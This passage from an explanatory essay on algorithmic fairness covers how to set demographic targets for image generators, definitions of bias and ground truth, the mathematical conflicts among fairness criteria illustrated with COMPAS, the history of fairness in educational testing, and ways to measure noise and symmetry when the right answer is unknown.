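# Can Fairness and Debiasing Goals Be Set Without a Universal Ground Truth?

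## What a fairness target is and what ground truth would mean

Algorithmic fairness studies whether computer systems treat people fairly when they score, sort or depict them. Debiasing is its practical side, in which engineers change the data, the model or the procedure to bring the results closer to some standard. Both need a standard, which can be surprisingly hard to supply. For example, if a user asks a text-to-image model, which turns written prompts into pictures, for a hundred pictures of "a doctor", how many should show women?

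If an image generator's target is equal numbers of women and men, 50 of every 100 doctors it draws should be women. If the target is the national workforce, an American user should get about 39, since women made up 39.2% of active physicians in the United States in 2025, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). A Japanese or Korean user should get about 25 and an Estonian user more than 70, based on 2023 figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If the target is the world's doctors, the number is about 44. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) put the female share at 43.9% in 2023. Even a huge archive of photographs can't settle which of these numbers is right, because it only shows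 what real doctors look like, and the question is what the program ought to draw.

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) describe software that lets the user choose the target, which can be a uniform mix, the US figures, the global figures or a custom mix. A language model looks up the statistics, attaches sources and a confidence score, and rewrites the prompt into variants such as "a doctor who is Asian". The image model then draws each variant in proportion to its share of the target. When the user had set the target directly in skin tones, Nizam and Davis scored the result as the sum of the squared gaps between each group's observed share pᵢ and target share qᵢ, or Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)². They ran 36 prompts on four older image models, looked mainly at skin tone, and found that the pictures shifted toward the declared target. They take no position on which target is correct, writing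 that people may reasonably disagree and that their aim is to make the choice visible.

The same calculation works for men and women. Here it is for two imaginary sets of 100 doctors, one with 45 women and one with none.

| Target | Women per 100 | Error with 45 women | Error with no women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| World workforce, 2023 | 43.9 | 0.0002 | 0.385 |
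| US workforce, 2025 | 39.2 | 0.007 | 0.307 |
| Japanese or Korean workforce, 2023 | about 25 | 0.080 | 0.125 |

The set with 45 women has too few for equal numbers, too many for the American workforce, and almost exactly the right number for the world's. An engineer told to "remove the bias" from it would not know whether to add women or remove them. The all-male set misses every target in the table by a wide margin, and real systems do produce similar sets. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six image models on hospital jobs. All six drew nurses as women every time, though about a fifth of the world's nurses are men, and five of the six drew surgeons as men in 92 to 100% of pictures. So we can often tell that an output is wrong before choosing a target, at least when all the candidate targets lie on the same side of the output.

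Researchers seldom argue for the target they use. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed studies written between 2022 and 2025 and sorted their goals into equal shares, a match with real-world statistics, and equal performance (pictures equally good, and equally faithful to the prompt, for every group). They found precise ideals such as an even gender split "largely undefended". They based this judgement on reading the papers, not on a count, but their examples support it. One audit they cite found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures, which is a serious failing only if the US workforce is the right standard. Many studies also name an ideal without saying how far from it is too far. They need to allow some margin because a generator that is equally likely to show a man or a woman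 will, by chance, produce fewer than 45 or more than 55 women in over a quarter of 100-picture samples.

Smith and colleagues do offer a defence, citing user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in a job. This finding could be used to argue for matching the group's share of the workforce, since viewers would come away with true beliefs, but also for showing equal numbers, since viewers would stop thinking of medicine as a man's job. It therefore makes the choice of target more important without showing which target is right.

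### Bias as departure from a standard

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation relative to some norm, which can be statistical, moral or social. Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. The predictions are statistically biased if they deviate from the historical data, and morally biased if they depend illegitimately on a student's gender. A model can have either fault without the other, so we can't say whether it is biased without specifying the norm.

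"Deviation from a standard" is too loose a definition of bias, though. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, object that a burglary deviates from the standard of legal behaviour and an athlete who fails a tryout falls short of the team's standard, yet nobody would call either biased. They prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account. Kelly starts with bias as a term of criticism, meaning a systematic departure from a genuine norm, but notes that people also call a coin biased without blaming it. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, and Kelly finds broken symmetries in the typical blameworthy cases too. Waters and Honenberger use this account to define bias in AI as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard".

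On this definition, much bias is harmless, and some of it is what the system is designed to produce. A hospital should send more resources to patients at higher risk, even though this treats patients unequally. A prostate-cancer model with more false alarms for men than for women needs no repair. Waters and Honenberger consider an asymmetry objectionable when it makes a system misrepresent something, distributes something unfairly, or departs from a valid ideal of reasoning, and even then the circumstances may excuse it.

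Each target for the doctors preserves a different symmetry. With equal numbers, the tally stays the same if the words "women" and "men" are swapped. The national share makes the pictures match the country's doctors, while the world share makes them match all the world's doctors, counting a doctor in Lagos as much as a doctor in Boston. A set with 39 women matches the American workforce but has unequal numbers of women and men, so an engineer who evens up the sexes breaks the match with the workforce.

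The account therefore requires a standard in each case, but not the same standard in every case. The standard must be "contextually relevant", and Waters and Honenberger leave the choice of standard to ethical judgement about particular cases.

The definition doesn't rule out a single deep principle that determines which symmetry is relevant in every context. Kelly's word "genuine" also matters, because condemning a bias, unlike remarking that a coin is loaded, implies that the violated standard has real authority. If any standard would do, the set with 39 women and the set with 50 would both be condemned, along with nearly everything else, and the charge would mean very little. A standard's authority must come from somewhere, and that source is usually called "ground truth."

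### Three things that go by the name of ground truth

In machine learning, ground truth is the answer that engineers treat as correct when they train or test a system. The term covers three different things, and people often switch between them when they argue about fairness.

In one sense, ground truth is a recorded fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a phone that unlocks by recognising a face. The person holding it either is the owner or is not, so the system can be plainly right or wrong. A generated picture of a doctor has no such fact behind it, because it does not depict a real person. Even where a fact exists, the record of it may be inaccurate. Courts want to know who committed crimes, but the data usually record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. Fazelpour and Danks warn that in many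 settings so-called ground truth is a biased proxy of this sort, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Their complaint assumes that there is a truth the record fails to capture.

The actual distribution in the world is different again, and it can be hard to measure. The 43.9% for the world's doctors is an estimate with a 95% uncertainty interval from 34.5 to 53.2%, which includes both the American share and an even split. The GBD collaborators had to combine almost 5,900 country-years of surveys, censuses, administrative records and published studies, and use a statistical model to produce comparable figures for 204 countries and territories. The American figures are firmer, but they vary enormously by specialty and place. Women are 67.2% of paediatricians and 7.0% of orthopaedic surgeons; they are 51.3% of physicians in the District of Columbia and 28.1% in Utah. The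 question of the real share of women among doctors therefore has a right answer only once someone specifies which doctors, where and when.

Calling data "representative" obscures a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes data that mirror the population from data that contain enough members of each group for the system to work equally well on all of them. A dataset that mirrors the population can still contain too few members of a small group for the system to work reliably on them.

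Ground truth could also mean moral truth, the truth, if there is one, about what is fair. Suppose a bank has entirely accurate data on income and wealth, and Black applicants have less of both on average because of past discrimination. On some accounts, the bank may compound that injustice by acting on the data. Correcting the dataset cannot settle whether the bank acts fairly, because there are no errors to correct, and two people who agree on every figure can still disagree about it.

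Separating the three makes a common argument look weaker. "Women are 39.2% of American physicians, so 39 in a hundred is the unbiased output" moves from a fact about a distribution to a claim about what a generator ought to do. That step assumes that pictures of doctors should mirror the workforce, which may be true, but the workforce statistics are not evidence for it. It is equally wrong to infer from disagreement over the fair number that the workforce share is a matter of opinion.

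### Accurate in one sense, biased in another

*The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes two ways a system can be right. It is descriptively accurate if it captures how things are, and normatively correct if it reflects how things ought to be, on some conception of what that is. People expect a camera only to be descriptively accurate. Deery and Bailey imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs whatever is morally objectionable in a scene. In a photograph of a robbery, it blurs out the robber, which ruins the photograph as a record and, as they note, as evidence for holding the robber to account.

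Deery and Bailey's main case is word embeddings, an older language technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similarly used words close together. An embedding model learns from enormous amounts of ordinary text. Such a model completes "man is to king as woman is to…" with "queen", and researchers at Boston University and Microsoft found in 2016 that it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker". That completion accurately reflects how people use the words, but it is a sexist output. Deery and Bailey argue that the model fails normatively *because* it succeeds descriptively, which creates the dilemma in their title. If engineers remove the association, they lose accurate and sometimes ethically useful information, but if they leave it in, they risk spreading it.

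The completion accurately reflects how the word "woman" is used but not what it means, since nothing in its meaning has to do with homemaking. Critics of large language models add that the training text under-represents marginalised speakers, so it misrepresents even usage. Deery and Bailey grant both points. A descriptive aim therefore also needs to specify what, and whom, it should describe accurately.

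Machine translation shows both kinds of rightness. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she". Google Translate used to render *o bir doktor* as "he is a doctor", but in 2018 it began to offer both versions. Without context, either translation is correct, so the old habit of choosing "he" was a bias but not a factual error. But when Deery and Bailey gave the system a Turkish passage about John's brother, who is a nurse, it returned "she is a nurse". This output was both stereotyped and factually wrong, because the passage had already established that the nurse was a man.

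Which aim comes first depends largely on the task. A speech-recognition program has to transcribe a sexist sentence as spoken. A program that captions photographs has more freedom, because many captions fit any one picture and it can avoid the demeaning ones without losing accuracy. For images of doctors, the priority depends on the user's purpose. Illustrations for a report on the American medical workforce should reflect that workforce, while a careers poster for schoolchildren might reasonably show as many women as men. If the prompt is only "a doctor", the developer has to assume a purpose.

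### Monism, pluralism, relativism and realism

How far such choices answer to anything beyond the chooser is a philosophical question, and the main positions on it have names.

Monism about fairness is the view that one fairness criterion (a precise condition, such as equal error rates across groups) or one underlying principle is correct. A monist can still accept different numbers of women on different posters and in different reports, because a single principle, such as avoiding harm, might yield 50 in one place and 39 in another.

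Pluralism holds that several standards are valid and can conflict, while others are mistaken. A pluralist could say that the equal standing of women and men matters, that truthfulness about the workforce also matters, and that neither reduces to the other. Some conflicts are unavoidable, since certain fairness criteria cannot all hold at once except in special cases. Conflicts are also harder to ignore in software than in politics. Fazelpour and Danks observe that citizens with different values can often back the same policy, whereas in a learning system different values almost always lead to different optimisation goals and so to different models.

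Relativism is the view that a standard is correct only relative to a person, group or culture. A target of equal numbers would be right relative to one community's outlook, a target matching the workforce share would be right relative to another's, and neither community would be more correct than the other. This claim is stronger than saying that the right number varies from country to country. The right number could vary with circumstances without depending on anyone's outlook, as the right dose of a drug varies with body weight.

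Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true and, in its usual form, that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, a whole society could be mistaken about which mix of doctors is fair.

The standard objection to pluralism, called the collapse objection, is that once pluralists give up a single truth, they can no longer call any standard wrong. Suppose a company adopts the casting of 1950s hospital films as its standard for pictures of doctors, and then produces a hundred pictures of men. A pluralist who wants to reject this standard needs grounds for doing so. If the grounds are a higher standard that sorts good standards from bad, that higher standard looks like the single truth and the pluralist is a monist, but if they are only the pluralist's own outlook, or that of the pluralist's society, the view looks like relativism. Pluralists have replies, but these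 need a fuller treatment of how pluralism differs from relativism.

A moral realist can also be a pluralist, because realism concerns whether moral claims are true independently of opinion, while pluralism concerns how many basic standards there are. The British philosopher W. D. Ross was both. He thought the moral order was as real as the structure of arithmetic and contained several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, which can conflict in a particular case. A pluralist like Ross denies that there is only one true standard but holds that standards can be true or false. Such a pluralist still needs a way to tell true standards from mere conventions, such as those reflected in the casting of 1950s films.

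## Mathematical limits on satisfying several fairness criteria

Several popular fairness criteria conflict mathematically. The conflict is easiest to see in tools that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because each prediction can eventually be checked against what happened.

### Demographic parity, error rates and precision

A tool that flags defendants as high risk satisfies *demographic parity* if it flags the same share of each group, regardless of who goes on to reoffend. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers this criterion well suited to hiring or college admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify in predicting crime.

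*Equal error rates* means that the false-positive rate is the same in each group, and so is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it misses.

*Equal precision*, also known as predictive parity, requires precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend, to be the same in each group. Many tools give a numerical score instead of a flag, and the matching criterion for scores is *calibration*. For example, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% should reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

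A defendant who will stay out of trouble cares about the false-positive rate, which is the chance of being flagged anyway, while a judge looking at a flag cares about precision, which is how often such flags are right. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) links error rates to the viewpoint of the person being assessed and precision to that of the decision maker. A tool can pass one of these tests without being any good, since a judge who flagged defendants by tossing a coin would meet both demographic parity and equal error rates.

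### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool that many American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It scores defendants from 1 to 10. Race is not among its inputs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to be labelled low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

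Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk labels were equally precise for both races, and Flores and colleagues replied that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova found support for all three claims in the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its precision was about equal for both races at any cut-off of 4 or higher, but its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cut-offs. Differences in criminal history explained only part of this inequality. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

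So both sides had their statistics right, but each had picked a fairness criterion that supported its position. This was possible because the base rates differed, with 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffending, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova's explanation is an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

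Here p is the group's base rate, FPR its false-positive rate, FNR its false-negative rate, and PPV its positive predictive value, or the precision of the flags. The identity comes from counting flags in a group of N people, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so at a precision of 80% there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ.

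Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 500 people reoffend, and in group B 200 do. The tool has a precision of 80% and misses 20% of reoffenders in both groups. In group A it catches 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 20%. In group B it catches 160 and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 who do not reoffend, a rate of 5%. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

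The designers could equalise the false-positive rates at 20% by wrongly flagging 160 people in group B. The tool's precision in that group would then fall to 50%, and nobody in group A would be better off. Alternatively, they could lower group A's rate to 5% and keep its precision at 80%, but the tool would then flag so few people that it missed 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

| What differs between the groups | Precision (A / B) | Reoffenders missed (A / B) | False-positive rate (A / B) |
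|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% |
| Precision | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Reoffenders missed | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% |

None of the three options meets demographic parity, since the tool flags different numbers of people in the two groups each time.

Chouldechova lists the same three options for COMPAS. If Black defendants had the same false-positive rate and precision (59%) as white defendants, the tool would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggests that letting precision differ may be preferable, at least in some cases, because unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a flag means 12 months in jail and no flag means none, the non-reoffenders in the first row of the table serve an average of 2.4 months in group A and 0.6 in group B. Her argument depends on the flag bringing a penalty. When agencies instead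 use risk scores to decide who gets help, a wrong flag does little harm to the person flagged, but a person who is missed goes without help.

### The general theorem

The identity allows an exception for a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because such a tool has a precision of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in every group, however many reoffenders it misses. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a stronger result for scores. It shows that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups.

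The core of the proof starts with calibration, which means that the scores in a group add up to its number of reoffenders. For example, if ten people have a score of 70%, their scores add up to seven, and seven of them reoffend. If x is the average score of non-reoffenders and y is the average score of reoffenders, then (1 − p)x + py = p in a group with base rate p. This simplifies to x + y = 1 for group A, with a base rate of 50%, and to 4x + y = 1 for group B, with a base rate of 20%. Since x and y must be the same in both groups, subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 3x = 0. So x is 0 and y is 1, and every non-reoffender must score 0% and every reoffender 100%. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and other solutions exist. One is to give everybody the same score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help a court identify who is riskier.

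The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so a panel of experienced judges estimating risks by hand would face the same limit. When two groups have different base rates, demographic parity conflicts with calibration, because calibrated scores average out to each group's base rate and the groups therefore get different average scores. Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates in yes-or-no prediction, unless the tool is as uninformative as a coin toss.

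Grazioso and colleagues found a rare exception to the conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates when there are three or more possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are no offence, a minor offence and a serious one. Both criteria can hold if the groups differ only in how their offences divide between minor and serious, and the tool treats minor and serious offenders alike. They found no such exception to the COMPAS conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions, and proved that these two criteria exclude each other under weaker assumptions than earlier proofs needed.

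### The same conflict in educational testing

American test designers ran into this problem some 45 years before COMPAS made the news. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by large employers and by universities with federal funding, researchers began to ask whether admission and hiring tests were biased. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace this research in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of some group. She compared scores on the SAT, a college admission test, with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that her definition neglected how colleges used the scores. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same for each group.

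Richard Darlington then restated the rival criteria as rules about how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with later performance, as in Darlington's graph, and the test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance. Cleary's criterion then requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and score (0.2 divided by 0.5), and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third criterion, under which people who perform equally well get the same scores on average whatever their group, requires 0.1 (0.2 times 0.5). Demographic parity requires zero. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria are incompatible unless the test predicts performance perfectly or group membership is uncorrelated with performance. These are much the same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

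In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick published an analysis that included what computer scientists now call equalized odds, the requirement of equal error rates. Research then nearly stopped, which Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute largely to the lack of a clear way to prefer one criterion over another. Robert Linn, a contributor to the debate, wrote that "Values are implicit in the models" and called on researchers to deal with those values openly. The episode suggests that machine learning did not cause the conflict between criteria and that another formula is unlikely to end it. It is much weaker evidence that no criterion is correct, since one of the disagreeing psychologists may have been right.

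### How much of the conflict survives in practice

The theorems above concern exact equality, which few people insist on. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what happens if designers tolerate a small gap, such as 5 percentage points. In the worked example, a better tool with a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 5% would have false-positive rates of 5% in group A and 1.25% in group B, which is within that tolerance. The gap also shrinks when the base rates are closer. If 40% of group B reoffended instead of 20%, the original tool would wrongly flag 13.3% of its non-reoffenders, against 20% in group A. Allowing group B's precision to fall from 80% to 78% would then cut the gap to just under 5 points.

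This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Bell and colleagues showed that "close" can be fairly loose. They formed 32 combinations of an outcome and a grouping, such as sex or race, from five datasets covering Ukrainian and Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and a survey of New York residents. For each combination, they searched for a list of people that kept precision and both error rates approximately equal across groups. They found such a list for 29 of the 32 combinations.

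The size of the base-rate gap mattered, but suitable lists were also easier to find when base rates were near 50%. Base rates for long commutes in New York were near 50%, and suitable lists existed covering anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people, even though the largest gap between racial groups was almost 21 points. For the Ukrainian German-language exam, the gap between rural and urban pupils was only about 18 points, but no list worked.

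Two limitations weaken this result somewhat. The search used the actual outcomes, so it shows that a suitable list exists but not that a model could find it in advance, a problem Bell and colleagues leave open. The tolerance can also hide the kind of disparity ProPublica alleged in COMPAS, where one group's false-positive rate was "nearly twice" the other's. For example, rates of 5% and 10% are within 5 points of each other, but one is double the other.

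Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a fixed tolerance also raises false alarms about small groups, where the measured gap is often noise, and overlooks real gaps in large ones. In a group with only 20 non-reoffenders, wrongly flagging one more person raises the false-positive rate by 5 percentage points.

### What the records are assumed to show

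Where the gaps stay large, somebody has to choose between the criteria, and the choice depends partly on how far they trust the data. The COMPAS data contain only the reoffending that authorities detected. Chouldechova points to FBI figures for 2015, in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, some of the difference between the recorded reoffending rates of 51% and 39% reflects policing, and the error rates calculated from those records are wrong too.

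Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, turn this worry into a general result. They distinguish the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as a college applicant's ability or perseverance, from the records that stand in for them, such as test scores and questionnaires, and from the final decision. They define a procedure as fair if it gives similar decisions to people who are similar in the real qualities. Nobody can observe those qualities directly, so guaranteeing fairness requires assuming something about them.

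One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the records closely match people's real qualities. If so, a procedure that treats similar records alike also treats similar people alike. The other assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have practically the same real qualities, so any large gap in their records comes from how people were measured. In that case, a procedure that gives the groups similar results avoids discriminating between them.

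Each procedure leads to wrong decisions if the other assumption is true. Suppose applicants from one group average 600 on an entrance test and those from another average 550. The scores alone don't show whether the groups differ in ability or the test created the gap. If the scores are accurate, a college that admits equal shares of both groups rejects some applicants who are better than others it admits. If the test created the gap, a college that admits by score rejects people who are as able as those it admits.

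Friedler and colleagues cite research in which some SAT verbal questions worked differently for Black test takers, which is indirect evidence that the scores may not measure ability accurately. But such studies compare people of equal ability, and Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the best available measure of ability is often the total score on the same test. If the whole test understates one group's ability, the comparison will not reveal it.

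The two assumptions also don't cover every possibility. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that groups may really differ and that a biased measurement may exaggerate the differences, in which case neither procedure comes with a guarantee. "We're all equal" can also be a policy instead of a belief. A college might accept that applicants from poor schools are less well prepared and still decide not to hold it against them, because they didn't choose their schools. A better test couldn't show that this policy is mistaken, because the policy concerns what applicants should be held responsible for.

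### Different people affected by the same fix

Designers can agree on the assumption and the criterion and still build models that give people different outcomes. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biased model that accepts too few women. One debiased model rejects a man the original accepted, and another accepts a woman the original rejected. Both have the same accuracy and demographic parity, but the first accepts a third of the applicants and the second accepts two thirds.

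They then tested how much this happens on five standard datasets. For each, they trained an ordinary model and several debiased models with similar accuracy and fairness scores, and recorded whose predictions each debiased model changed. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. This measure is strict, because one method that changes very few predictions is enough to make the overlap small. On the credit data, one method changed 0.4% of predictions and another changed 18.4%, so the overlap could not have been much above 2%.

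The same debiasing method can change different people's predictions each time it is run. On the COMPAS data, a method that trains the model against an adversary changed 16.5% of predictions in an average run, but only 1.5% of people had their prediction changed in all ten runs. For many defendants, the effect of debiasing therefore depended on the randomness of training. Another method, which works without randomness, avoided this problem and changed the same 13.6% of predictions every time.

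Krco and colleagues consider this arbitrariness a new form of unfairness. It is hard to defend as a fair lottery, because nothing in these methods ensures that the people affected have equal claims, and none of those people knows that a lottery is taking place. There may also be good reasons to prefer one debiased model to another, for instance that it accepts more women instead of rejecting more men. Those reasons have to come from outside the fairness criterion, because both models satisfy it equally well. Even a single correct fairness criterion, if there is one, would therefore not be a complete standard for making decisions.

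### What the theorems leave open

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three statistical conditions cannot hold together outside two special cases. This refutes the view that fairness always demands all three exactly and is always achievable, but not the view that fairness demands one of them. The theorems are sometimes read as proof that fairness is impossible, which amounts to "mistaking the map for the territory", according to a reply by Green and Hu quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

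A monist can therefore accept the mathematics. Brian Hedden, for example, defends calibration as the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness requires, and Fabian Beigang argues that the criteria stop conflicting once they are properly restated. A pluralist can accept the mathematics too, and will say that a court gives up something that mattered whichever row of the table it picks. A relativist needs a further premise, that only people's outlooks could make one row better than another, and no theorem about error rates establishes it. Similarly, Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining ranked votes meets a short list of reasonable conditions, but it doesn't show that all voting systems are equally good.

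In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) draw a pluralist conclusion from the conflict. They argue that developers should keep incompatible metrics and optimise for them jointly, partly because each metric expresses how some group understands fairness, and dropping it would leave that group unrepresented. They are right that two values can clash without either being false. But a clash doesn't show that both are valid, and the argument from representation would also justify keeping a metric that expresses a group's prejudice, which is the collapse objection again.

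A stronger argument for pluralism is that conflicting criteria can still agree on many cases. In the earlier option with equal 20% false-positive rates, the tool caught 160 of group B's 200 reoffenders and wrongly flagged 160 other people. A second tool might treat group A the same way and wrongly flag as many people in group B, but catch only 100 of that group's reoffenders. Miss rates would no longer be equal, precision would be even less equal than before, and nothing would improve. Someone who cares about error rates and someone who cares about precision would both reject the second tool, without having to settle which of them is right about COMPAS.

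## What can be measured when the right answer is unknown

Researchers could calculate COMPAS's error rates from arrest records. They cannot do the same for sentencing, because no later event shows how many years a burglar should have served. But they can still measure some of the faults in such decisions.

Suppose three judges read the same file and choose sentences of 3, 5 and 7 years. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, call such random scatter "noise" and use "bias" for judgements that are off in a consistent direction. The average sentence here is 5 years and the judges differ from it by −2, 0 and +2, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 8/3, whatever the right sentence is. The bias is the average sentence minus the right one, so it is +1 if the right sentence is 4 years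 and −1 if it is 6. Someone who doesn't know the right sentence can therefore calculate exactly how inconsistent the judges are, but can't tell whether they are too harsh or too lenient.

Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. They cite a study of American asylum cases allotted to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. If each application has a right answer and the two caseloads were alike, these figures show that there was a lot of error, though not which judge was closer to the truth. If half the applicants deserved asylum, the first judge wrongly rejected at least 45% of applicants and the second wrongly admitted at least 38%. Whatever share deserved asylum, the two error rates add up to at least 83%, so at least one judge was wrong in more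 than 41% of cases.

Reducing noise usually reduces error too. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. For the three judges, that is 1 + 8/3, or 11/3, whether the right sentence is 4 years or 6. If all three moved to the average of 5 years, the error would fall to 1 in both cases. A guideline that moved them all to 7 years would also remove the noise, but the error would rise to 9 if the right sentence were 4 years. A computer program that always gives the same answer to the same question has no noise of this kind, but it can still be badly biased.

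Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of the book, points out that the book concedes in its small print that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because these may have no true value. Sentencing seems to be such a judgement. If it is, the argument that consistency improves accuracy fails there. But one can still argue that two people who did the same thing should not serve 3 years and 7 years just because they came before different judges. That argument relies on the moral standard that like cases should be treated alike, not on there being a right sentence.

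The review also suggests that variation may do less harm than agreement when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Unequal harm alone does not make this true. If each year too many is three times as bad as each year too few, the three judges still do less harm on average by all choosing 5 years, whether the right sentence is 4 or 6. Agreement can do more harm when an error becomes much worse past a certain threshold. If three engineers each set the limit for one lift, at 8, 10 and 12 people, and the true limit for each lift is 9, two of the lifts are unsafe when full. If the engineers all choose 10, all three lifts are unsafe when full.

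### Swapping a name or a group

A symmetry test changes one feature of a case and checks whether the output changes. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe one for online medical advice. The tester writes two patient profiles that differ only in the name, one common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other among Americans of African descent, and compares the recommended treatments. The tester doesn't need to know the correct treatment, only that it shouldn't depend on the name. Tests of political bias in chatbots use paired prompts in a similar way.

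If changing only the patient's name changes the treatment, something is wrong, but the test doesn't show what to change. When one patient gets a strong painkiller and the other doesn't, the second may be undertreated or the first overtreated. The test also can't detect bad advice that a system gives to everyone. Generative models' answers can shift with small changes in wording, a reliability problem that *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) discusses. A tester therefore has to run many pairs and check whether swapping the name changes the answers more than rewording the prompt does.

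Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A name is only a small part of what ethnicity involves, and Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination. Comparing two job applications that differ only in the name doesn't account for the possibility that one applicant would have had a better work history if earlier employers had been fair.

Every symmetry test also depends on a decision about which cases count as alike. That decision is easy when the test swaps names but often harder when it swaps sex, since a doctor should ask a woman with abdominal pain whether she might be pregnant and needn't ask a man. Comparisons between whole groups raise the same question. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments.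 Women were more likely than men to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women did worse if all applicants to the university count as alike, but mostly didn't if the comparison is limited to applicants to the same department. Which comparison is right depends partly on whether the university should be held responsible for how it divides places among departments, and the admission figures can't show that.

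A general version of the idea is Friedler and colleagues' requirement that similar people receive similar decisions, which computer scientists call individual fairness. It needs a formula for how similar two people are for the task, and the researchers who first proposed it suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply one. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining similarity. They prefer to ask what the system would have decided if the same person had belonged to another group. If the group is a visa applicant's religion, a tester has to decide whether the applicant's country and job would have been different too. This takes a theory of what causes what, and several such theories can fit the same data.

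### A health algorithm that predicted spending

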